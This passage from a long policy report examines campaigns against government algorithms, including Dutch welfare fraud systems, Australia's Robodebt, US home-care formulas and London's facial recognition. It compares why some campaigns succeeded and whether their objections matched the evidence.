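Both systems count as stopped, but much more is known about why Smart Check failed. Nobody outside the government can say whether SyRI was biased, or whether a better version would have caught more fraud. The researcher Maranke Wieringa told Vervloesem that the government might build a "SyRI 2.0", the same system with more transparency. The judgment did not rule that out, because the judges had objected to SyRI's safeguards rather than its aim.

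Amsterdam gave journalists the code of several versions of Smart Check and ran tests on applicants' data for them. This openness helped critics, who could cite the city's own figures. Disclosing nothing also carries risk, since the government's refusal to explain SyRI's model was a main reason it lost in court. Secrecy may still have helped SyRI last longer. Its legal basis survived for six years, while Smart Check lasted only about three months in live use.

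The Smart Check pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test on past applications and fail one on new applications, so a government that relies on the first test alone may miss the problem. The pilot doesn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible, because the city tested one model, with a badly chosen threshold, for one summer. For de Zwart, even a successful pilot would not have settled whether the city should score applicants at all.

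### What Dutch agencies use now

The government decided in April 2020 not to appeal the SyRI judgment. The national employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems, and the tax office shut one down after an investigation by the data protection authority, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. But IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* found the immediate effects limited. Also in April 2020, the government introduced a bill on data sharing between public and private partners. Critics named the bill "Super SyRI", and *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) considered it arguably more invasive than SyRI.

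Rotterdam had its own welfare algorithm. In 2021 the city's audit office found that poor literacy moved people up the list of potential fraudsters, and that the city had no documentation of how the algorithm worked. City officials replied that automated selection let them bother fewer people. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten answered that leaving everyone else in peace did not make up for treating one group with prejudice, and they asked the council to halt such profiling. Journalists later obtained the algorithm and, by accident, its training data. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the algorithm scored people on criteria such as age, sex and marital status. Rotterdam has since suspended it.

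Amsterdam relies on caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023. Amsterdam and Leiden have also dropped an older "Fraud Scorecard" that used applicants' gender, neighborhood and education. Other Dutch municipalities were still using algorithms to look for welfare fraud in mid-2023. It is hard to say how many do so now, because most authorities have refused to disclose their systems, citing privacy and intellectual property.

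## Robodebt and the Arkansas home care algorithm

Australia's Robodebt scheme and a home care algorithm in Arkansas affected people more directly than SyRI did, by taking away money and care. Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and the Arkansas algorithm from 2016 to 2018. People complained about both early on, but it took lawsuits to stop either program.

### How income averaging created debts

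Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits each fortnight based on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office supplied a yearly figure. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who could not prove that they had reported correctly received a demand for repayment.

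For example, a student might receive benefits from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December, then graduate and work from January to June. She would earn nothing for the first 13 fortnights and A$2,000 in each of the next 13, or A$26,000 for the year. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$200, she would be entitled to the full A$500 each fortnight while studying.

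Robodebt would spread the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treat her as earning A$1,000 in each. On that income, her benefit would have been only A$100. The calculation would therefore show an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10 percent penalty, which the government added to some debts, would bring the bill to A$5,720, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging works only for people who earn about the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who studied the scheme for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Many people on benefits are in one of those groups. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone might need payslips from a job they had left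 five years earlier.

The government had reasons to want an automated check. Some recipients do under-report their income, the law requires the government to recover overpayments, and investigating each case by hand is expensive. Ministers expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A single formula also treats every file the same way, but this one consistently got irregular earnings wrong. It was cheap partly because recipients had to investigate their own cases.

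### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person had actually earned each fortnight. The department told the agency developing the scheme that new legislation would be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes these findings from the inquiry.

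By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. Recipients began comparing their debts online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. Power to Persuade's *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice* credits the campaign to Asher Wolf, Lyndsey Jackson and an organizer who used a pseudonym. They collected people's accounts and encouraged them to challenge their debts. The accounts showed that the errors were widespread, which no one could have known from a single Centrelink letter.

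The government paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems with the rollout, but kept averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated and concluded that April that the scheme complied with the law. The system then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The investigation failed as an independent check because it relied on information from the department it was checking, and the government could now cite its conclusion against critics.

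Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, also used information about individual recipients in the media to counter criticism. The inquiry called this an abuse of power and found that it discouraged people from speaking out. That was a particular problem for #NotMyDebt, which relied on recipients to tell their stories.

Recipients won appeals at a government tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each decision covered only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such rulings, so officials could accept a loss and keep using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security decisions.

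The inquiry concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. According to The New Daily (2023), it also found that the scheme would probably have ended that year if Christian Porter, then the social services minister, had promptly sought legal advice. #NotMyDebt had made the problem public early enough for ministers to act. But opponents had no contract renewal or council vote to influence, and the ministers who could have stopped the scheme were defending it.

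### The test cases

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019, first on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. After she sued, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for a judge to decide. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, who had discovered that January that the government had taken her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Information Age.

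The government had told Amato that she owed A$2,754. SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* reports that the debt came to A$1.48 when officials recalculated it from her actual fortnightly earnings. Cancelling her debt could not fully end the dispute, because the government had held her money for months and she could claim interest on it.

On November 25, 2019, a week before the hearing, the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in averaging Amato's income, adding the penalty and seizing her refund. It agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Two days later the judge made orders by consent. Their central point, as reported by The Canberra Times, was that nobody could have been satisfied, on the basis of averaged income, that Amato owed the debt.

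The government had already decided to stop relying on averaging alone, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September that aspects of the method were unlawful. Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister, called the change one of several "refinements" and made "no apologies" for collecting debts, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in ‘robo-debt’ benefits programme*. The test cases still deserve most of the credit for the change, because officials had avoided getting a definitive legal opinion for almost five years, until they faced having to defend averaging in court.

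### Refunds, settlements and blame

The government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had recovered from 381,000 people and to cancel the remaining debts. A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021, but about 45 percent of those paid received less than A$100, SBS News reported. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was illegal, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

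A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. The commission could compel witnesses and documents, and it made public thousands of records that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In its 2023 report, the commission found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Scott Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, and he rejected the findings against him.

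The new evidence supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action applied in 2024 to reopen the settlement. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, again without admitting liability, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. He thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was especially strong for the period after 2017, but no court has tested that claim at trial.

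Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who repaid money, and A$1,000 for people who repaid nothing but can show that the debt harmed them. An individual assessment can pay more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness or other personal injury. People can claim if a debt contributed to a relative's death and the death made them mentally ill. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should start in mid-2028, 12 years after some people received false debts in 2016.

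The company that financed the reopened case asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation fund, and Beach allowed A$35 million. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company has appealed. Beach accepted that no other funder was likely to have taken on the case, so it might not have gone ahead without the company.

Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the savings the government had expected. Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and in March 2026 found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled colleagues preparing the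 Cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred no one for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies using automated decisions in general explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to challenge a decision, and release the rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. It also wanted a public body with the power to audit such systems. Because legal aid lawyers had done so much to expose Robodebt, it asked the government to consider their public interest work when setting their funding.

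### How Arkansas set home care hours

Arkansas pays for helpers who get disabled people out of bed and wash, dress and feed them so that they can live at home. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgment to decide how many hours of help they got. The state then kept the assessment but used an algorithm to set the hours. The algorithm sorted people into "Resource Utilization Groups" based on their answers, and each group had a fixed number of hours.

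The plaintiffs alleged that the change cut their care by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whom Colin Lecher interviewed for The Verge in 2018, lost the same share of her care, going from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

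Lecher reported that about 60 of the symptoms and conditions in the assessment affected the result, and a change in a few of them could move someone to a different group. If, for example, one group received 32 hours of help a week and the next received 40, a single answer about breathing trouble could change someone's help by eight hours a week, even though their daily needs were nearly the same. Literal answers could also make the result wrong. One assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated.

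Some of the errors were in the software. The company that set it up for Arkansas used a version that left out problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Clients saw only their new number of hours, so they would not have been able to see either mistake.

The state had reasonable grounds for using a standard tool. When nurses set the hours, two people with similar disabilities could receive very different amounts of care depending on who assessed them. Some clients may have been getting more help than they needed while others did not get enough, and fixed hours for each group made spending easier to control. But consistent assessments can still leave people with too little care. Clients who disagreed with a nurse could ask her to explain her decision, whereas the assessors using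 the algorithm could not explain its results.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

Clients started calling Legal Aid of Arkansas in 2016, and one of its lawyers, Kevin De Liban, worked out how the algorithm grouped people. He and his colleagues sued in federal court for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. A second lawsuit, in state court, challenged the rule that had introduced the algorithm. The coding mistakes came to light when people who understood the system had to answer questions about it under oath. Clients described going without food or lying in soiled clothes when no helper was there.

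In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state, agreeing that the clients were likely to win and that losing care would do them harm that money could not repair. In May 2018 a lower court judge struck down the rule because the state had not properly told the public about the algorithm before adopting it. The ruling ended the algorithm's use for everyone in the program, including people who had not sued.

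The ruling concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm, so Arkansas could still use a different one after giving proper notice, and it did so in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the clients' lawyers, describes the new system as simpler but harsher in one respect. It found 30 percent of the people in the program ineligible for any care, and many lost their help before they had a chance to appeal. The lawyers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Some of those people may have been ineligible, but the state should have heard their appeals first.

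### Idaho's long lawsuit

A similar system had been in dispute in Idaho since 2012. The state used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. One of them, a 30-year-old man identified in court papers as K.W., had severe epilepsy and needed trained staff with him at all times. The formula cut his budget by more than $20,000, Courthouse News reported. When he and others asked how the formula worked, the state said it was a trade secret.

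Like Arkansas, Idaho was under pressure to control costs. Its Medicaid enrollment had risen from about 185,000 in 2008 to nearly 229,000 in 2012, according to Boise State Public Radio (2014). But the judge in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (Counsel Stack) pointed out that care at home can be cheaper than care in an institution. If cuts to home care force people into institutions, the state may pay more.

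The ACLU of Idaho sued in January 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, according to the ACLU. The lawyers hired experts to examine it, who found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the records they meant to base it on because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. In 2016 the judge ruled against the state. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* reports that by then an earlier court order had been restoring about $30 million a year in assistance to about 4,000 people.

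The case took over $40,000 in expert fees and 2,000 hours of attorney time. At a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour, the attorney time alone would have cost $500,000. Divided among 4,000 people, that time comes to half an hour each, so the lawsuit was a bargain for the group. No single client, though, could have paid for it or would have had a financial reason to. Winning plaintiffs in such cases can recover legal fees from the state, but this also takes time. In 2021 the two sides were still arguing over whether one set of fees should be $115,730 or roughly $99,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2021).

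Idaho agreed to build a new system, but secrecy became a problem again when the state wanted to withhold the manual for its new assessment because the publisher did not allow people to see it. The ACLU of Idaho reported that a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, even during appeals, "defies logic". In 2024, 12 years after the lawsuit began, the court appointed an expert to help the two sides create a system that complied with their settlement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

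### Delay, compensation and the people left out

The Australian test cases forced a concession in less than a year, but Robodebt had been running for more than three years before the first one began. The losing party in an Australian court usually has to pay the winner's legal costs, so suing the government over a debt of a few thousand dollars is not worth the financial risk. Idaho's clients went to court sooner, and the early court order protected their care during the long case. Such an order can matter more to the people affected by a system than the final judgment.

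Compensation was easier to arrange in Australia because the government had records of whom it had charged and could return the money. Arkansas could restore a client's care hours, but it could not provide the meals and baths the client had already missed. US federal courts also generally cannot order a state to pay benefits it wrongly withheld, so the rulings most helped clients who were still alive and in the program.

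Robodebt's new settlement excludes people who received a notice, supplied their real earnings and were then given a debt that did not rely on averaging. Beach considered this fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them, although some objected that they had been through the same anguish. Only about 34 percent of the people who could register did so, and the rest will miss the new payments, even though the first settlement did not require registration. Beach acknowledged that many group members plausibly struggle with bureaucracy. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

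## Why some campaigns won and others lost

Most of the campaigns described so far got at least part of what they wanted, and successes alone are a poor guide to why campaigns win. If most of the winners had newspaper coverage, the coverage may have helped, or journalists may cover nearly every controversial system, including those that stayed in use. Three studies have examined larger sets of cases, and several failed campaigns help test their conclusions.

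### Three studies of abandoned systems

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had cancelled or paused. Thirty-one were already in use, and another 18 entries were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use. They recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society groups in 26, critical media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy or bias were a factor in 13, and critical government reviews in 12.

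These counts overlap, so they don't show how much each factor contributed. With the less common factors included, they add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system. "Legal action" is a broad category that covers ten court challenges and nine bans that city councils passed. Eight of the ten court challenges succeeded, but a list of cancelled systems leaves out most lawsuits that failed.

Judging whether any factor on the list made cancellation more likely requires knowing how common it was among systems that stayed in use. Media investigations, for example, figured in 24 of the 61 cancellations, or 39 percent. If 400 similar systems had stayed in use and journalists had investigated 160 of them, or 40 percent, investigations would have made no visible difference. Nobody knows the real figure for surviving systems, because most governments don't publish lists of the systems they use.

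*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) traced 40 campaigns, including ones that failed. Of these, 24 had led the owner to abandon the system in at least one place. Some of the systems were private, such as chatbots and hiring software. The paper divides the campaigns into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot went through most of these phases. In February 2017, the city began forecasting crime hotspots with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University without telling the public. Discovery came in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. In the diagnosis phase, students at the university filed records requests, which revealed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighborhoods involved. Dissemination came in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing,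 when the students formed a coalition, held online teach-ins and collected about 3,600 signatures. The closest thing to a dialogue was the city's reply that the pilot "has ended". The decision came that September, when the city council banned predictive policing. The death phase covers the aftermath, such as compensation for people a system has harmed or the vendor's sales to other cities.

Johnson and colleagues warned that their list of phases is not a set of instructions and that campaigns can skip or repeat phases. They also found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than government systems, partly because people who use a chatbot know it exists, while people scored by an agency may not know about the system. Most owners who gave up a system did so by choice. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often years.

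The success rate of 24 out of 40 is weak evidence of how often campaigns succeed in general. The researchers chose cases that spanned different fields and had enough public sources to reconstruct events, so campaigns that got little attention are probably underrepresented.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) draws partly on evidence from inside organizations. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases. For several other factors, the paper's text and summary table give slightly different counts. Feedback from users, experts and campaigners contributed in 48 or 45 cases, legal concerns in 38 or 37, and development problems, such as poor accuracy, in 26 or 23. Organizational reasons, such as changed priorities,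 rarely appear in the public record, with a count of 3 or 10 cases.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems and got 28 usable responses. Respondents described 12 abandoned systems and five they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Development problems contributed in 14 of these 17 cases and ethical concerns in only three. Insiders may know reasons that never become public. But many of the surveyed systems were business tools abandoned before outsiders could object, so the results don't show that the public explanations in the database are wrong.

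### London, Allegheny County and Jordan

London's Metropolitan Police has kept expanding live facial recognition despite years of opposition. In February 2024, its system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court and lost in April 2026.

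The official summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes a narrow challenge to the police's policy on live facial recognition. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. They did not claim that the technology was unlawful in principle, that the policy was disproportionate, or that the police had breached their equality duty. The judges rejected their argument because the policy allowed only three kinds of deployment, set criteria for watchlists and required senior approval.

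An earlier victory may have made this argument harder to win. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police lacked clear criteria for whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, which in effect showed police forces what their policies needed to specify. The London policy of September 2024 had such criteria.

The High Court also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because it found that she had taken on the role of an advocate. It refused to consider expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. A city council could have considered all of this evidence. Page (2026) observed in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. LBC reported that both claimants said they would try to challenge the ruling.

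The police announced a further expansion two months later. They had tested cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street, a major shopping street, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). British Transport Police, a separate force that polices the railways, is extending its own trial to Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

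Commissioner Mark Rowley argued that policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The government has promised a law on facial recognition, and the rights group Liberty wants the police to pause until it exists (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). Polling found that most Londoners had concerns about the technology (Jaffer, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, 2026), although people can have concerns and still want the police to use it.

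London does have an elected mayor whose policing office can block a police purchase. That office stopped the police from awarding Palantir a £50 million software contract, and Palantir later settled its claim that this was unlawful, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. It is unclear whether campaigners influenced the decision, and no similar decision has stopped the cameras.

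In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, officials use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives families a risk score, to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Critics objected, among other things, that it gives higher scores to parents with developmental disabilities. The county revised its method but kept the tool. Social workers who screen calls with such tools can override the scores, so officials can argue that the software only advises.

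Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool modeled on Allegheny's for four years when the Associated Press reported in April 2022 that tools of this kind could harden racial disparities. US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon immediately contacted the department to ask about bias, and within two weeks of the article the department decided to drop the tool, according to Johnson and colleagues. Allegheny kept its tool despite similar criticism. Oregon's tool was still a pilot and a senator was asking about it, whereas Allegheny's was part of the county's normal work. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

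Jordan's Takaful program, which began in 2019 with World Bank funding, uses an algorithm to help select poor households for cash aid. The algorithm considers 57 factors, which the government has refused to publish. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and concluded that the algorithm wrongly disqualified people in need. By October 2022, the agency running the program had stopped using the algorithm to set the amount of aid, after complaints that this was "arbitrary and confusing", but still used it to decide who was eligible. Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023, and several large news outlets covered them, but the algorithm was still in use in early 2024.

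### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases in order of speed, measured from when a system became a public issue or, where that date is unclear, from when opponents first acted against it. The times are therefore approximate.

| Case | Stage reached | Who could decide | Allies | Means used | Time to decision | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamanca robot | Bought, not delivered | School board, under state pressure | Teachers' union, state commissioner | Press, letters | 2 weeks | Still on hold |
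| San Francisco armed robots | Proposed policy | City supervisors | Three supervisors, rights groups | Protest between two votes | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Oregon child welfare tool | Pilot | State agency | US senator | Press | 2 weeks | No known return by 2024 |
| New York Digidog | In use | Police, mayor | Council members | Public criticism | A few months | No, back in 2023 |
| San Francisco face recognition | Tested | City supervisors | Civil rights groups | Local ban | 4 months | Mostly, with some breaches |
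| Los Angeles LASER | In use | Police and their commission | Stop LAPD Spying Coalition | Records lawsuit, hearings, audit | About 1 year | Yes, but related methods continued |
| San Diego plate readers | In use | City council | Labor council, privacy board | Annual review, hearings | About 1 year | Yes, so far |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | Live pilot | City government | Welfare recipients' groups | Advisory council's objection | 20 months | Yes |
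| Dutch SyRI | In use | National government, court | Union, privacy groups, UN expert | Lawsuit | Almost 2 years | Yes, but other profiling continued |
| Pittsburgh crime forecasts | Pilot | City officials, council | Students | Records requests, petition | Almost 2 years | Council passed a ban |
| Arkansas home care | In use | State agency, courts | Legal aid lawyers | Lawsuits | About 2 years | No, new algorithm in 2019 |
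| Los Angeles PredPol | In use | Police | Stop LAPD Spying Coalition | Hearings, protest | About 2 years | Yes, but related methods continued |
| Australia's Robodebt | In use | Ministers, court | Legal aid lawyers | Online campaign, test cases | Almost 3 years | Yes, with refunds |
| Detroit face searches | In use | Police, court | Civil liberties lawyers | Lawsuit | 4 years | Court can enforce rules until 2028 |
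| Santa Cruz crime forecasts | Already dropped | Police chief, council | Mayor, police chief | Local ban | Unclear | Yes |
| London live face recognition | In use, expanding | Police, courts, Parliament | Big Brother Watch, Liberty | Lawsuit, campaigning | Not stopped | – |
| Allegheny child welfare tool | In use | County | Researchers, journalists | Outside studies, press | Not stopped | – |
| Jordan's Takaful | In use | National agency | Human Rights Watch | Interviews, report | Not stopped | Still in use in 2024 |

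The clearest pattern is that officials moved fastest when they had little to lose by stopping. San Francisco's police had never armed a robot and did not rely on face searches. Salamanca could leave its robot with the manufacturer while officials talked to the state. Australia's government, however, was counting on savings from Robodebt, and Arkansas needed some way to set care hours for thousands of people, and both governments fought in court. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that owners gave up stand-alone products more easily than systems that other work depended on.

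A campaign's success seems to depend less on the system's purchase price than on whether the agency can return to its earlier process. Amsterdam had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, but its caseworkers could resume screening applications themselves. SyRI doesn't fit this pattern, because the Dutch government defended it to the end of the trial even though agencies had barely used it.

Early opposition helps for much the same reason, because nobody depends on a system that isn't running yet. It also gives critics time to gather evidence before anyone comes to harm. Missouri published its plan for a home care algorithm in advance, and legal aid groups, researchers and nurses used the details to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. They found that many would face severe cuts. But early opposition can still fail, as it did in Los Angeles, which accepted a police robot dog after protests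 had delayed the vote. Governments also stop systems after launch, as they did with half of those that Redden and colleagues found.

Officials have to decide whether to keep a system when its contract comes up for renewal or it is due for a scheduled review, but they may well keep it. Fort Wayne and Columbia dropped Flock's cameras when their contracts came up for renewal, while Oklahoma City renewed its contract despite widespread opposition. San Diego's council approved the city's license plate readers at one annual review, then rejected them at the next after a scandal over their use. Campaigners in London had no scheduled vote of this kind.

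Visible victims helped campaigns less consistently. In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, British exam boards used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which determine university places. Students protested as soon as they saw their results, and the boards withdrew the grades within a week. Robodebt wrongly charged hundreds of thousands of people, yet it ran for almost three years after they began comparing their debts online. The students all got their grades at once and could see that they were not alone, whereas Robodebt's victims received separate letters over several years and could each suspect a mistake in their own paperwork. Thompson's experience was also well documented, but it was of little use to a court reviewing the wording of a policy.

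Johnson and colleagues described press coverage as a turning point in several campaigns. Since they selected cases with plenty of public sources, they were likely to find a lot of coverage whether or not it mattered. The Salamanca and Oregon decisions came within two weeks after news stories, but in both places someone with influence over the agency also took up the complaint. News coverage of Takaful had no comparable effect. Coverage probably works best when it reaches an official who can and will act.

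Such an official can also be a higher authority, as in Salamanca, where the state education commissioner intervened. But appealing to a higher authority is risky because it may side with the agency, as Australia's ombudsman did over Robodebt and the High Court did in London.

Support from both parties visibly helped only the campaign against Flock. A campaign in one city can evidently succeed without it, as those that won bans in San Francisco and Santa Cruz did. It matters more when opponents must win in hundreds of places with different politics. Several Texas communities, for example, dropped Flock after their Republican governor turned against it.

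The table can't fully separate these explanations. Salamanca had early opposition, press coverage, an easy way to withdraw and a higher authority, and removing any one of them might have changed the result. In each of the quick wins, an official could easily say no and had an immediate reason to do so. That explanation is plausible, but 18 cases are too few to prove it.

Speed also did not ensure a lasting result. Chappidi and Singh left many database entries out of their analysis because the system had come back or had never really gone away. Malta, for example, stopped a "Safe City" video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Pittsburgh's students took two years, but they won a ban that the police can't lift on their own.

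### Who deserves the credit

Officials seldom admit that protesters changed their minds. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners explained publicly why they had given up a system, although those who did often mentioned harm. Admitting harm might encourage lawsuits. An official who cites the budget instead avoids that risk and can more easily bring the system back later. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics considered a source of misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

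Official explanations can also give opponents too much credit. When New York's police cancelled their lease on Digidog, they blamed public criticism. This meant they did not have to say whether a robot they had deployed only a handful of times was worth the money. Campaigners also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since a reputation for winning attracts members and donations.

Poor performance is an especially ambiguous explanation for a program's end, because the campaign against the program may have led someone to measure its performance. In Los Angeles, opponents of LASER asked for the audit that exposed its poor records, so a researcher could reasonably attribute the program's end to protest, a critical review or doubts about effectiveness. Opponents may also have prompted such doubts in some of the 31 cases where Redden and colleagues recorded them. Amsterdam, however, had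 planned its own test of Smart Check and would probably have seen the same bad results without any opposition.

Researchers can describe the same cancellation differently. According to Redden and colleagues, concerns about racial bias led Pittsburgh officials to cancel the policing pilot. Johnson and colleagues report only that the city declared the pilot over in the same month as the students' petition. If the pilot had already ended on its own, the students deserve credit for the ban but not for ending the forecasts. The two studies also give different years, 2019 and 2020, for when the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol.

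A campaign may also hasten the end of a program that would have ended anyway. Los Angeles dropped PredPol less than four years before the software's maker closed at the end of 2023, so the city would have lost its supplier in any case. But the police might have continued the forecasts with a new vendor, because SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of the technology and has kept versions of it going.

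Internal emails, draft budgets and interviews with the officials who made the decision would be better evidence than public statements. Redden and colleagues interviewed 23 people with direct experience of cancelled systems, but for some cases they struggled to find anyone willing to talk and relied heavily on published material.

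## Did the objections match real risks?

Whether a campaign succeeded is a poor guide to whether its objections were right, because officials gave up systems fastest when they had little to lose by stopping. One way to judge the objections is to list what opponents predicted and check whether a later audit, court case or study confirmed it, contradicted it or left it open.

This test works only for factual claims, such as that a system makes mistakes, treats one group worse than another or will be misused. Other objections are value claims that the government should not do something even if the system works. One way to tell them apart is to ask opponents whether they would accept the system if it never made a mistake. Anyone who says yes should drop the objection once the errors are gone. Hans de Zwart, who opposed Amsterdam's Smart Check on principle, would presumably say no, and evidence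 of accuracy could not prove him wrong. Supporters can similarly be asked whether they would still want license plate cameras that solved no extra crimes.

### The test applied to the earlier cases

| System | What opponents predicted | What the evidence shows | What data can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamanca robot | Students would become attached to it | Open, since no student used it | Whether a tutor should look human |
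| New York's Digidog | Police would use it to watch poor neighborhoods | Open, with few recorded uses | Whether police should have such machines |
| San Francisco's armed robots | Distance would make killing easier | Open, with one US case | Whether police may kill by robot |
| LASER | It would target people unfairly | Poor records confirmed, racial bias disputed | Whether police should rank people |
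| PredPol | Its forecasts would reinforce biased policing | Shown in simulations, probably weak in Los Angeles | Whether forecasts should direct patrols |
| Police face searches | False matches would lead to wrongful arrests | Confirmed, rate unknown | Whether police should be able to identify anyone |
| Flock cameras | Officers and outside agencies would misuse the data | Confirmed, rate unknown | Whether police should record where everyone drives |
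| SyRI | It would be biased against poor people and migrants | Open, because the model stayed secret | Whether the state may search everyone's records for fraud |
| Smart Check | It would wrongly flag honest applicants | Confirmed, but caseworkers did so too | Whether the state should score applicants |
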